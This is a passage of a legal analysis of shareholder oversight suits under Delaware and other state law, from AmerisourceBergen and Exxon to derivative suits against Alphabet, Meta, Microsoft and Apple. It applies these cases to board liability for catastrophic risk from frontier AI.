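Suits over trouble in a large company's secondary unit, or in one narrow practice, are closer precedents for a technology company with a frontier-model business than the Boeing case, because Boeing earned most of its profit from airliners. There are only a few such suits, and the main ones concern a cancer-drug pharmacy owned by AmerisourceBergen, opioid prescriptions at Walmart, cigarette deliveries at FedEx, a hacked reservation database at Marriott and sexual harassment at McDonald's.

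It is easy to confuse three questions in these cases:

- Is the unit central to the company, so that losing it would threaten the whole?
- Is the risk central to the unit? Sterility is central to a pharmacy that fills syringes, even if the pharmacy hardly registers in its parent's accounts.
- Did the board know that the company was breaking the law? Directors can know about lawbreaking in a trivial unit and miss it in the largest one.

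Blue Bell had only one business, so food safety was central to the whole company. In a larger company, a risk can be central to one unit but not to the company as a whole. This matters more for a no-system claim, which depends heavily on centrality because it concerns what the board should have been monitoring, than for a red-flag claim, which depends mainly on what the directors knew.

### AmerisourceBergen's syringe pharmacy

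AmerisourceBergen, which renamed itself Cencora in 2023, distributes drugs across the United States. From 2001 to 2014, one of its subsidiaries ran a pharmacy in Dothan, Alabama, that moved cancer drugs from vials into syringes for doctors to inject. Manufacturers put slightly more than the labelled dose in each vial so that users can draw a full dose. The pharmacy collected this "overfill" and used it to fill orders, so it sold more doses than the company had paid for.

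The pharmacy was a small part of its parent company. Case Briefs Co's *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*, a study aid for law students, puts the program's profit at just over $14 million a year at its peak. The parent earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so the pharmacy supplied a few percent of its profit at most. The pharmacy's staff worked in a 1,000-square-foot room, which tripled in size after the parent's board approved an expansion in 2006.

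The pharmacy program led to $885 million in criminal and civil payments, about 60 times its best annual profit. In Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan's *Appellants' Corrected Opening Brief* (2024), the shareholders said that the pharmacy's clean rooms routinely tested positive for bacteria and that about 100 syringes a week contained foreign particles, which employees called "floaters". The pharmacy filtered these syringes and sold them. According to the Department of Justice's *AmerisourceBergen Corporation Agrees to Pay $625 Million to Resolve Allegations*, the company falsely claimed that the subsidiary was a pharmacy. In 2017 the division that owned it pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for failing to register it with the FDA and agreed to pay $260 million. A civil settlement the next year added $625 million.

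In August 2020, Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock refused to dismiss a shareholder suit over oversight at AmerisourceBergen. He wrote that the company was a "relatively more complex corporation" than Blue Bell or Clovis, but that the concept of mission-critical risk could still apply (quoted in McLaughlin and McGovern, *Director Oversight Duty Claims*, 2020). The company made, distributed and packaged drugs in a highly regulated industry, and the rules at issue protected the health and safety of patients.

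Glasscock applied the "mission critical" label to compliance with drug safety rules, not to the pharmacy. Drug safety mattered across the whole company, so the pharmacy's small profit did not rule out the label. Much therefore depends on how a judge describes the risk. Registering one syringe-filling pharmacy with federal regulators is a minor matter at a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but drug safety is about as central to a drug distributor as food safety is to an ice cream maker.

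A shareholder of a technology company would want the same broad description, but AmerisourceBergen, though large, was not very diversified, because it only supplied pharmaceuticals. A technology company's other businesses do not share catastrophic AI risk in the same way.

Because this was a red-flag claim, the shareholders could not rely on the "mission critical" label alone and had to identify warnings that had reached the directors. McLaughlin and McGovern describe three. In 2007 an outside law firm reported that AmerisourceBergen had not integrated the pharmacy and its immediate parent into its compliance system. In 2010 Michael Mullen, formerly the division's chief operating officer, filed a whistleblower suit in which he called the program an "overfill laundering scheme", and the directors signed an annual report that disclosed the suit. Then the Department of Justice served a subpoena,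 which the board's minutes never mentioned. The company had produced heavily redacted minutes, and Glasscock inferred in the shareholders' favour that the board had not discussed the subpoena. National Law Review's *Chancery Court Sustains Derivative Action Alleging Caremark Claims* notes that his ruling covered the company's officers as well as its directors.

### The argument that the pharmacy did not matter enough

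AmerisourceBergen then took back control of the suit through a special litigation committee. A Delaware board can appoint such a committee of independent directors to investigate a derivative claim and ask the court to end it. AmerisourceBergen's committee ended up with one member, Dennis Nally, a former chairman of the accounting firm PwC's international network. Over seven months, his investigation covered about 220,000 documents and 77 interviews and produced a 365-page report. Nally concluded, among other things, that the pharmacy's operations were not "mission critical" for AmerisourceBergen under *Marchand*, and so gave the company no strong basis for suing its directors.

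Of all these cases, this one comes closest to an argument that a unit was too small to matter. In *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou* (2023), Glasscock recorded the committee's conclusion about the unit's centrality and dismissed the suit without ruling on that point separately. He had to decide whether the committee was independent, had investigated in good faith and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions, and he found ample grounds elsewhere in the report. The shareholders appealed, but no argument heading in their brief addresses the committee's view of centrality. Directors of other companies can cite this as an argument that a judge left undisturbed, but not as a holding that small units fall outside the doctrine.

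The committee's view is also compatible with the 2020 ruling, because drug safety could be mission critical at AmerisourceBergen even though one pharmacy in Alabama was not. Neither opinion explains whether a court should use the broader or the narrower description when the two lead to different results, which may be the hardest question for a technology company.

The directors' knowledge mattered more in 2023. State inspectors had passed the pharmacy five times between 2007 and 2013, and the company's lawyers believed that state rules, not the FDA's, governed it. Mullen first complained about kickbacks and drug prices, and added allegations about FDA registration and contamination only in an amended complaint. That complaint stayed under seal until prosecutors showed it to the company in January 2016, two years after the pharmacy had closed. Given these facts, Glasscock thought the shareholders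 were unlikely to prove either kind of oversight claim.

One episode in his account shows how a warning from a small unit can fail to reach a large company's board. In early 2012 a compliance manager checked 869 of the pharmacy's prescriptions and found a proper patient name on only 59. The FDA might treat a business that shipped syringes without patients' names as a drug repackager, which would need federal registration. A committee of senior managers heard about the problem in February. In March another management committee left it off the list of incidents for the board's Audit Committee because the practice appeared to comply with state law. Federal agents searched the pharmacy four months later.

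News from a small unit passes through many people before it reaches the board of a large company, and at each stage someone can reasonably and in good faith decide that the directors need not hear it. When the directors never see the warning, a red-flag claim becomes very hard to bring, and the shareholder is left with a no-system claim, where the mission-critical label matters most. This is more likely to happen with a remote subsidiary than with the main business.

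Shareholders separately sued largely the same people over AmerisourceBergen's distribution of opioids, which was part of its main business. The Delaware Supreme Court revived that suit in December 2023, a month after Glasscock dismissed the one about syringes. Justice Traynor, writing for the court, put the company's share of the wholesale drug market at about 30 percent and its liability in a 2021 settlement at over $6 billion. The trial judge had found the warnings about opioids so numerous that the directors "were wrapped in them". Trouble in a company's main business tends to generate lawsuits, subpoenas and newspaper stories that directors cannot avoid seeing, so they usually know about it, even though the law treats centrality and knowledge separately.

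### Directors who knew and responded

FedEx's directors plainly knew that shipping cigarettes carried legal risk. Federal and state laws restrict these shipments, partly to prevent buyers from evading tax, and FedEx had already paid penalties for breaking them. LexBlog's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claim* (2021) describes the shareholder's argument in *Pettry v. Smith* that a report of misconduct had put the board on notice in 2012 and that the directors should compensate the company for a $35 million settlement. The settlement was about 0.05 percent of FedEx's revenue of almost $70 billion in its 2019 financial year, and cigarettes can only have been a tiny part of what it carried.

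Vice Chancellor Slights, who had allowed the Clovis claim, dismissed this one in June 2021. He did so because the complaint's own allegations showed that the board had kept itself informed and taken steps to fix the problem, according to Sherry's *Chancery extinguishes case against FedEx board for illegal cigarette shipments* (2021). Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Board Oversight of Legal Compliance* adds that the audit committee was also briefed and that the judge declined to second-guess the remedies. The directors had postponed some further measures until related lawsuits ended, but Morris James' *Chancery Reasons That Board's Decision To Address Alleged "Red Flags"* reports that Slights did not regard this delay as bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in February 2022, according to Skadden's *FedEx Secures Affirmance in Stockholder Derivative Suit* (2022), a notice from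 the defendants' lawyers.

A suit against the directors of Walgreens ended the same way in 2024. Walgreens pharmacies had dispensed insulin pens in full boxes of at least five even when a prescription called for fewer. Hogan Lovells' *Clem v. Skinner* recounts that the company received a demand from government investigators in 2016, learned of a whistleblower suit in 2017, and eventually settled and changed the practice. The judge wrote that claims which "quibble with the timing or success of corrective action necessarily fail". Zurn quoted that line in the second Boeing case.

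Harassment complaints at McDonald's came from headquarters and from restaurant workers across the country, so the problem was not confined to one unit. The company had about $19 billion in revenue in the year before the suit, $8 billion from restaurants it ran itself and $11 billion from franchised ones. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster found in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that the shareholders had adequately alleged red flags. Workers filed a wave of harassment complaints with a federal agency in 2018, workers in ten cities went on strike, and a senator wrote to the company. In December the directors learned that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, had pulled an employee onto his lap at a staff party in front of more than 30 colleagues, and that someone had reported an earlier incident.

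The directors still won. They kept Fairhurst in his job with a reduced bonus and a final warning, a decision Laster called debatable. But during 2019 they worked with management on new policies, training, outside consultants and support for franchisees. A shareholder has to show more than a "weak, inadequate, or even grossly negligent" response, and the record showed that the directors had made a real effort to address the problem. The board fired Fairhurst in November 2019 after another incident.

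The court reasoned similarly in the Marriott case, *Firemen's Retirement System v. Sorenson*. Marriott bought the Starwood hotel group in 2016 and discovered two years later that hackers had breached Starwood's guest reservation database, exposing the details of hundreds of millions of guests. Although the database belonged to an acquired business with a minority of Marriott's hotels, Vice Chancellor Lori Will regarded cybersecurity as a growing concern for boards in every industry. She nevertheless dismissed the suit in October 2021, because the directors had received regular reports on cybersecurity and had not knowingly let the company break the law. In a sentence that Zurn later quoted, she wrote, "An attempted yet failed remediation effort generally cannot implicate bad faith."

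Marriott is probably the most useful of these cases for directors of a technology company. It suggests they can concede that a risk is important and still win if they monitored it and made some effort to reduce it.

### Why knowledge can be enough

A red-flag claim can succeed even if the court does not find the risk mission critical. How central the risk is to the business mainly helps a judge infer bad faith, and a shareholder needs that inference less when there is direct evidence that the directors knew about a problem and chose to ignore it.

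Laster set out the theory in the McDonald's case without mentioning how central the harm must be to the company's business. He wrote that directors cannot be loyal if they "consciously ignore evidence" that the company is suffering or will suffer harm. The rule against deliberate lawbreaking also has no exception for small units. In the second Boeing case, Zurn repeated the principle from the Massey Energy ruling that no one can be loyal to a company while "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law".

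The best example of such a claim at a company with truly different businesses involves Walmart. It sells groceries and general merchandise, and health products, including prescription drugs, bring in about a tenth of its US sales. Opioids were only part of that tenth. In 2011 Walmart signed an agreement with the Drug Enforcement Administration about how its pharmacies would handle suspicious prescriptions. Shareholders alleged that directors and officers knew the company was breaching both the agreement and federal drug law. In *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters' Pension Trust Fund v. Walton* (2023), Laster let the pharmacy claims proceed, and the parties settled for $123 million the following year. Walmart could have survived without selling opioids, but that is not a defense to an allegation that its directors and officers knowingly let it break the law.

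*Hughes v. Hu* (2020) departed further from the *Marchand* pattern because it involved no dangerous product. The company, which made electric-vehicle parts, had to restate three years of accounts. McLaughlin and McGovern point out that it was not a single-product company subject to mission-critical regulations. The claim survived because the audit committee knew of serious accounting problems, usually met only once a year, never for more than an hour, and left the problems to the managers who had caused them. Accurate accounts are arguably critical to every listed company, so the case offers little guidance on small units. But it shows that a shareholder can win at this stage without tying the failure to the company's main product.

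Directors' knowledge has to concern the specific problem, however, which protects directors of diversified companies. MetLife sells life insurance and also takes over other employers' pension obligations. Under a 2012 settlement with regulators, it improved its search for people it owed life insurance money. It did not make the same improvements in the pension business, where it had lost track of retirees, and it eventually took a $510 million charge. In 2020 the Court of Chancery accepted that a prudent person might have seen the connection between the two businesses, but it considered the failure to see it at most bad management and dismissed the claim. J.C. Penney's directors had benefited from similar reasoning in 2019. They knew that the retailer had paid $50 million to settle claims about misleading price comparisons on its own and exclusive brands, but the judge in that case did not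 treat this as a warning about its pricing of other goods.

The directors of a technology company could rely on *MetLife* if they had learned of a dangerous failure in one AI product and done nothing about another product. The defence would be weaker if both products ran on the same model and the report to the board had traced the failure to that model.

The kind of knowledge directors have also matters. The boards at FedEx, Walgreens and Walmart faced identifiable laws and actual enforcement, so a shareholder could point to something the company was legally bound to do. When directors know only that a lawful product is dangerous, judges usually treat the danger as a business risk, as the Court of Chancery did with the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. A report to the board that the company's model could help someone build a weapon would be alarming, but it would not by itself show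 that the company was breaking the law.

### The executive who runs the unit

In January 2023, shortly before he dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, Laster held that corporate officers owe oversight duties too, and he refused to dismiss the claim against Fairhurst. An officer's duty generally covers the area he or she runs, but an officer who comes across a sufficiently serious problem elsewhere may have to report it. The shareholder must still prove bad faith.

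The size of the rest of the company matters little when an executive is in charge of a single unit. The head of an AI division could hardly argue that AI was too small a part of the business to deserve attention, because AI would be that executive's whole job. If the executive counts as an officer of the parent company, a shareholder could bring a claim over the division's risks without first proving that those risks are central to the parent.

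The demand-futility rule applies to suits against officers too, so a stockholder who sues without first asking the board to do so must show that asking would have been futile. In the second Boeing case, Zurn dismissed the claims against 13 officers and the directors on that ground alone. An officer who hid warnings from an otherwise careful board may therefore be liable in principle but face no suit on the company's behalf unless the board decides to bring one.

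### The cases compared

| Company and main business | Where the trouble arose | Share of the company | What the ruling turned on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmerisourceBergen: drug distribution | A pharmacy that filled syringes | Just over $14 million profit at its peak, a few percent of the total at most | 2020: directors allegedly ignored warnings about mission-critical drug safety rules. 2023: a committee reasonably found no breach | Proceeded, then dismissed |
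| Walmart: general retail | Opioid prescriptions | Part of a health business with about a tenth of U.S. sales | Alleged knowledge that the pharmacies were breaking the law | Pharmacy claims proceeded, then settled for $123 million |
| FedEx: parcel delivery | Cigarette shipments | No figure, but very small | The board was informed and acted | Dismissed and affirmed |
| Walgreens: pharmacies | Billing for insulin pens | One practice within the main business | The company responded and changed the practice | Dismissed |
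| Marriott: hotels | Starwood's reservation database | A minority of its hotels | The board monitored cybersecurity | Dismissed |
| McDonald's: restaurants | Sexual harassment | The whole workforce | Directors knew and responded | Directors' claims dismissed; the claim against the head of human resources survived an early challenge |
| MetLife: insurance and annuities | Retirees it had failed to trace | One of several core businesses | Directors did not connect problems in two businesses | Dismissed |

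The outcomes do not follow the size of the unit. The AmerisourceBergen claim survived in 2020 although the pharmacy was tiny, and the McDonald's directors won although the problem affected the entire workforce. The claims that went forward against directors alleged that the board knew of legal trouble and did nothing, while boards that had responded, even slowly or badly, won. None of these claims was dismissed because the unit was small. But none of the cases clearly shows a shareholder succeeding because a board had no system for monitoring a small unit. That is the claim a shareholder would most likely bring over an AI catastrophe that nobody had warned the directors about.

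Seven companies are too few to support more than a tentative pattern, and nearly all of these rulings came at the pleading stage. The exception is the 2023 AmerisourceBergen decision, which followed an investigation that had produced a full record. Based on the complaint, Glasscock had called the subsidiary a criminal enterprise, but on the full record it looked more like a business whose lawyers had misjudged which regulator oversaw it.

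## The Exxon shareholder suits and the law of the state of incorporation

Exxon is a much weaker precedent than Boeing for board oversight at very large companies, though discussions of the subject often pair the two. Exxon's shareholders sued over what the company had said about climate change, and no court appears to have decided whether its board neglected a mission-critical risk. The case is more useful for showing how much a derivative suit depends on the state in which the company is incorporated. This matters for Microsoft, which is not incorporated in Delaware.

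### What the shareholders alleged

On 2 May 2019 two shareholders filed derivative suits against Exxon's directors and senior officers in the federal court for northern Texas. Both suits accused the company of "intentionally misleading the public" about climate change and its effect on Exxon's prospects, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *In re Exxon Mobil Corp. Derivative Litigation*. The suits claimed breach of fiduciary duty, waste and unjust enrichment, and the court later combined them with several others.

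Shareholders had already written to the board, beginning in November 2016, to demand that it investigate. ExxonMobil's *Nominal Defendant's and Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Brief in Support* (2021) sorts their complaints into four theories:

- **Stranded assets.** Climate regulation would stop Exxon from extracting all its oil and gas, so it should have written down part of its reserves.
- **Carbon costs.** Exxon told the public that it planned its projects around a higher future cost of greenhouse-gas regulation than it actually used.
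- **Proved reserves.** Exxon failed to warn investors that it would have to take some reserves off its books at the end of 2016.
- **Impairment.** Exxon should have reduced the stated value of its natural gas assets in the Rocky Mountains at the end of 2015.

All four suits concern figures and statements that Exxon gave to investors. In *Marchand* and the first Boeing case, by contrast, the shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring a danger to people's lives. The Exxon board's own inquiry did cover how the directors had supervised the accounting for reserves and carbon costs. But a ruling on that oversight would have concerned financial reporting, and so been closer to *Hughes v. Hu* than to Boeing.

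Exxon is also less diversified than its size suggests. Climate policies that cut demand for oil and gas would hurt most of its business. Even if a court had clearly ruled that climate risk was mission critical at Exxon, the ruling would have had little bearing on a company whose businesses do not share the risk in question.

### Why New Jersey law applied

Exxon had its headquarters in Texas and its shareholders sued there, but it had been a New Jersey corporation since 1882, when it registered as the Standard Oil Company, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). American courts generally follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs the relations between a company, its directors and its shareholders, wherever the company operates or the shareholder sues. Without this rule, directors of a national company could owe different duties in each state.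 Federal courts also follow state law on these matters, including on whether independent directors may end a derivative suit.

In Delaware, a shareholder can sue without first asking the board to act if the shareholder shows that asking would be futile ("demand futility"). New Jersey requires every shareholder to ask the company in writing first, and the board can refuse. If the company then moves to dismiss the suit, the court by statute "shall" do so if independent directors decided in good faith, after a reasonable inquiry, that the suit was not in the company's interest. If most of the board was independent, the shareholder has to prove that the directors acted in bad faith or that their inquiry was unreasonable.

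The statute also lets directors count as independent even if the suit names them as defendants or they approved the challenged act, as long as they did not benefit personally. A New Jersey judge can dismiss the suit without considering whether the oversight claim has merit, which a Delaware judge ruling on demand futility must consider. In *In re PSE&G Shareholder Litigation* (2002), the New Jersey Supreme Court explained that a judge reviews the procedures the board followed and not "the substantive decision of the board".

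That case involved a dangerous technology, nuclear power. Shareholders of PSE&G, an electric utility, blamed its directors for mismanaging its nuclear plants. The board hired a law firm, which conducted 30 interviews, reviewed more than 43,000 pages and produced a 124-page report. The court let the board's refusal stand largely because it found the investigation reasonable.

Boeing is a Delaware corporation. If Boeing were incorporated in New Jersey, the shareholders who sued over the 737 MAX would have had to first ask the board in writing to act. The board could then have asked a few outside directors and a law firm to investigate the crashes. If they had advised against suing, the judge would have reviewed their investigation rather than the board's oversight of safety. The suit might still have survived, because a judge could have doubted that any honest inquiry would clear the board,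 but the court might never have ruled that airplane safety was mission critical.

### How Exxon used the rule

Exxon's board set up its inquiry in January 2017 under three outside directors, each of whom had run a large health-care company. They hired the law firm Simpson Thacher, which interviewed 25 people, reviewed 1.25 million pages and spent more than 5,000 hours over almost three years. Its 275-page report found no wrongdoing. By then a New York judge had also rejected the state attorney general's similar claims against Exxon after a 12-day trial. On 29 January 2020 the board, which had ten outside directors among its 11 members, unanimously refused the shareholders' demands.

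The inquiry concluded that suing Exxon's own directors and officers would weaken the company's defence in related lawsuits and government investigations. This was one of the reasons for refusing to sue, and almost any company could give it after a disaster. A technology company facing claims from the victims of an AI catastrophe could justifiably give it too, because a complaint alleging that its board ignored the danger would help every other plaintiff.

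ExxonMobil's *Nominal Defendant's and Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Brief in Support* (2020) asked the court to end the case because of the board's decision. The lead plaintiff, Samuel Montini, responded by requesting evidence about how the board had reached that decision. A year later Ed Kinkeade, the judge in *In re Exxon Mobil Corporation Derivative Litigation*, denied the request in a two-page order but allowed Montini to amend his complaint (Kinkeade, 2021). The amended complaint borrowed allegations from a suit by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that Exxon had exaggerated the environmental benefits of its products. In September 2021 Exxon again moved to dismiss, repeating its main argument and adding that no shareholder had asked the board to investigate the new allegations.

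It is unclear how the case ended. The last entry in the Climate Litigation Database is Exxon's reply brief of 29 October 2021, but the database is not the court's docket and may have missed a later decision on the motion, a settlement or a withdrawal. Kinkeade's 2021 order does not discuss the directors' oversight duties, and none of the other decisions the database lists appears to concern them. The Exxon case is therefore not authority for or against applying the mission-critical standard to a large company.

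### The 2026 verdict for Exxon

A separate case over some of the same disclosures did reach a jury. In 2016 a Pennsylvania pension fund filed a securities class action against Exxon and several executives, alleging that they had misled investors about the cost of climate change, the Rocky Mountain gas assets and the company's reserves. On 14 May 2026 the jury found for the defendants on every count. It deliberated for less than four hours in a case worth $3 billion, according to Paul, Weiss' *ExxonMobil Wins Complete Defense Verdict in Rare Securities Class Action Jury Trial* (2026), an announcement by one of Exxon's law firms. Kinkeade, who also presided over this case, later refused to order a new trial.

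By then the case had little to do with climate change. In 2023 Kinkeade had shortened the period the class action covered because Exxon had "sufficiently rebutted" the allegations about carbon costs, as Law360's *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corporation et al* reports. The jury decided a narrower dispute about the value and profitability of the Rocky Mountain gas operations and of Exxon's Canadian bitumen, a heavy form of oil, according to Bloomberg Law's *ExxonMobil Wins at Securities Trial Over Downturn Accounting* (2026). The D&O Diary's *Rare Securities Suit Trial Results in Defense Verdict in ExxonMobil Case* (2026) also notes that the climate allegations, prominent in the original complaint, had faded by trial. It reports that only about 30 of more than 7,000 securities class actions since 1996 have gone to trial, so any verdict is unusual.

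Even a verdict on climate disclosures would not have settled an oversight claim. A securities claim belongs to investors who bought or sold shares, and they must prove that the company made a materially false statement. Federal law governs the claim wherever the company is incorporated. An oversight claim belongs to the company and concerns whether its directors tried in good faith to monitor it. Managers can mislead the market about a risk that the board monitors closely, and a company's annual report can accurately describe a risk that its board never discusses. Both failures can also occur together, as they did at Clovis. At Exxon, none of the directors who refused the shareholders' demands was a defendant in the class action.

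### Where the four technology companies are incorporated

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are Delaware corporations, and Microsoft is a Washington one. None of them appears to have reincorporated elsewhere as of December 2026. *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas* (Walter 2026) lists Tesla, Dell, Coinbase, Dropbox and DoorDash as examples of companies that have left Delaware or announced plans to. In January 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was discussing a move to Texas.

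*Marchand* and the Boeing decisions therefore apply directly to the directors of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. A judge applying Washington law to Microsoft's directors may follow those decisions but does not have to.

Washington courts often look to Delaware on corporate law. In *In re F5 Networks, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2009), the Washington Supreme Court adopted Delaware's approach to demand futility, so a Microsoft shareholder, unlike an Exxon one, can try to sue without first asking the board. *Caremark* and *Stone* are the obvious candidates for the standard of oversight liability in such a suit. Adopting *Marchand*'s stricter treatment of mission-critical risks would go further, and no Washington appellate court seems to have done so.

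Washington's statute may also protect directors better than Delaware's. Both states let a company free its directors from damages for some breaches of duty, but Washington's exclusions are narrower. They cover intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, improper distributions to shareholders and improper personal benefits, but unlike Delaware's, they don't cover bad faith in general. A shareholder could argue that knowingly neglecting a duty is intentional misconduct, and a court might well agree. But the argument is harder to make when the board never set up a system to monitor a risk than when it ignored a warning that the company was breaking the law.

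Microsoft shareholders can also challenge a board that refuses to sue. In *Barovic v. Ballmer* (2014), a federal judge in Washington faulted the Microsoft board for investigating a shareholder's demand without interviewing the regulator concerned. A settlement required Microsoft to monitor its own compliance, and the regulator might have had "highly material information" about what that involved. This account comes from ExxonMobil's *Reply in Further Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2021), which argued that Exxon's inquiry was different because its investigators had reviewed what the company gave to regulators. *Barovic* concerned the quality of an investigation, not the standard for oversight, so it leaves open whether a Washington court would follow *Marchand*.

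### What a move to Texas would change

Exxon is no longer a New Jersey corporation. On 27 May 2026, 71.3 percent of its shareholders voted to move its legal home to Texas (Bloomberg Law, *Exxon Investors Approve Texas Redomicile Plan*, 2026), and Walter dates the change to 1 July. Exxon said the move was logical for a company based in Texas since 1989 (Dang and Kumar, *Exxon Wins Shareholder Backing for Legal Move to Texas*, 2026). The two main firms that advise investors on how to vote had opposed it, arguing that it would make suing harder.

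Texas, like New Jersey, requires shareholders to ask the board before they sue, and lets independent directors end a suit after a good-faith inquiry. Senate Bill 29, a 2025 law, also lets a public company bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than a minimum stake, which the company can set as high as 3 percent of its stock. The law presumes that a public company's directors acted in good faith, and requires a shareholder to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

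In March 2026 Kinkeade dismissed a suit against the directors of Southwest Airlines because the plaintiff owned only 100 of about 491 million shares, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). Southwest had set its ownership threshold at 3 percent, or nearly 15 million shares. Exxon did not adopt a threshold when it moved, according to *Legal baseline · New Jersey → Texas*, an unsigned website about the change. If it had adopted one of 3 percent, a shareholder would need well over 100 million shares to sue, and Montini had 623.

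For a technology company, a 3 percent threshold would nearly abolish derivative suits. At a company worth $3 trillion, the necessary stake would cost $90 billion. Few investors other than founders and the largest asset managers hold that much, and those founders and managers seldom bring such cases. Almost nobody could then ask a court to consider how central frontier AI was to the company.

Meta could make such a move most easily because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes. Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Is Headed Home* points out that Exxon, unlike many companies that have moved to Texas, had no dominant shareholder and had to persuade a majority of its investors. A court would probably still judge the directors' conduct before the move under Delaware law, so moving would protect them most if it came before any disaster.

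## Oversight suits against the boards of large technology companies

Shareholders have sued the boards of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple on the companies' behalf, mostly over antitrust, privacy and copyright. The two biggest cases settled in 2025 and the AI cases have barely begun, so the suits have produced little law on what is mission critical at a company with many products. But they show which risks shareholders think are worth suing over, and how shareholders try to connect those risks to the whole company.

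### Antitrust at Alphabet

In December 2021 investors filed two derivative suits against Alphabet's board in federal court in California. They alleged that mismanagement had led to "multi-billion-dollar antitrust liability", as Law360's *Bucks County Employees' Retirement System v. Page et al* (2021) reports. Two public pension funds, from Detroit and Bucks County, Pennsylvania, led the combined case. The *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* lists 12 individual defendants, including the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

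Federal judges then ruled in separate government lawsuits that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search (August 2024) and illegally monopolized parts of the market for online advertising technology (April 2025). When the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) on 30 May 2025, the shareholders could cite both rulings. They could also easily present antitrust as a central risk, because search brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue in 2024.

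Alphabet agreed to spend at least $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a board committee for risk and compliance, which had been the audit committee's job. The $500 million is Alphabet's own spending, not damages from the directors, and $50 million a year is about 75 minutes of the company's 2024 revenue. Judge Rita Lin asked both sides for further briefing in June and sent them questions before a hearing, according to the filings listed on *Welcome to the Alphabet, Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page run by Scott+Scott, one of the funds' law firms. The funds filed their unopposed *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) in August. Lin had to decide whether the settlement was fair, which she could do without deciding whether antitrust compliance was mission critical.

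The new committee may matter more than the money. If it regularly discusses catastrophic AI risk, a claim that the board had no system for overseeing that risk would be very hard to win. If it spends its time on antitrust instead, it would help the directors little more than Boeing's audit committee helped Boeing's in the first case.

In a similar case, a retirement fund sued Apple's directors and executives in February 2026 over billions of dollars in penalties, settlements and other costs that it blames on anticompetitive conduct, according to Apple World Today's *Apple's board of directors and execs sued for allowing anti-competitive conduct* (2026).

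### Privacy at Meta and Alphabet

The Meta case went further than any other oversight suit against a large technology company. In 2012 Facebook, as Meta was then called, accepted a consent order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that restricted how it handled users' data. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on up to 87 million users. In 2019 Facebook paid the FTC $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

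Facebook shareholders sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, where Vice Chancellor Slights let them inspect company records in 2019. The consent order helped their case because they could point to a binding legal obligation rather than an ordinary business risk. In May 2023 Vice Chancellor Laster refused to dismiss the central claim, that directors and officers had knowingly let the company violate the order. A claim that Mark Zuckerberg had sold shares on inside information also reached trial.

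The trial opened before Chancellor McCormick on 16 July 2025. The shareholders wanted 11 current and former directors and officers to repay the company more than $8 billion. The parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified, for an amount later disclosed as $190 million. This was about 2 percent of what the shareholders had sought, but more than Walmart's $123 million settlement and less than Boeing's $237.5 million. Very few oversight cases reach trial, and because this one settled, McCormick never ruled on the evidence.

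Privacy is plainly central to Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising that relies on personal data. But the shareholders did not need to rely on that, because they could cite an order addressed to the company and its $5 billion payment for allegedly violating it. They also argued that the defendants knew about the violations. Like the Walmart claim, theirs relied largely on alleged knowledge of lawbreaking, whereas the claim in *Marchand* relied on the risk's centrality to the business.

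A newer suit against Alphabet makes the argument about centrality openly. The Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System, a pension fund, asserts that data privacy is mission critical for the company and that the board gave only the appearance of overseeing it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026), an article on an AI news site. The fund filed in the federal court for northern California. It cites, among other things:

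- Google's early practice of reading users' emails, and its collection of private data from home Wi-Fi networks;
- record penalties over YouTube's treatment of children under 13;
- more than $2 billion in costs from state attorneys general's actions over location tracking and the "Incognito" browsing mode;
- a $350 million settlement for concealing privacy breaches from stockholders, and more than €600 million in French penalties.

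These privacy failures occurred in email, mapping, video and web browsing. That range helps the fund, because a director cannot easily dismiss privacy as one small unit's problem when it has been expensive in so many. Drug safety was a company-wide concern at AmerisourceBergen in the same sense. Catastrophic AI risk is harder to present as company-wide because it has not yet cost several divisions money.

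### The suits over AI training

In April 2026 a shareholder sued the board of the software company Adobe, alleging that the directors had knowingly let the company train AI on other people's copyrighted material, The D&O Diary reported. Similar suits followed, and the AI and copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted the August suit against Apple's leaders as the fifth in the United States, after cases involving Nvidia, Microsoft and Adobe (*Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit*, 2026). The blog also reported that Microsoft's leaders have faced three, all in the federal court for western Washington.

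The table compares the suits against Apple and Alphabet with the first of the three against Microsoft.

| | Microsoft | Apple | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | *Anderson v. Nadella* | *Rosen v. Cook* | *Rosen v. Pichai* |
| Filed | 30 June 2026, Seattle | 14 August 2026, San Jose | 11 November 2026, San Jose |
| Law of directors' duties | Washington | California | Delaware |
| Law the company allegedly broke | Copyright | Copyright; Illinois biometric privacy | Copyright; Illinois biometric privacy |
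| Claims | Breach of fiduciary duty; misleading proxy statements; unjust enrichment | Breach of fiduciary duty; misleading proxy statements; waste of corporate assets | Breach of fiduciary duty; misleading proxy statements; unjust enrichment |
| "Mission critical"? | Yes, of intellectual property | No | No sign of it in press accounts |
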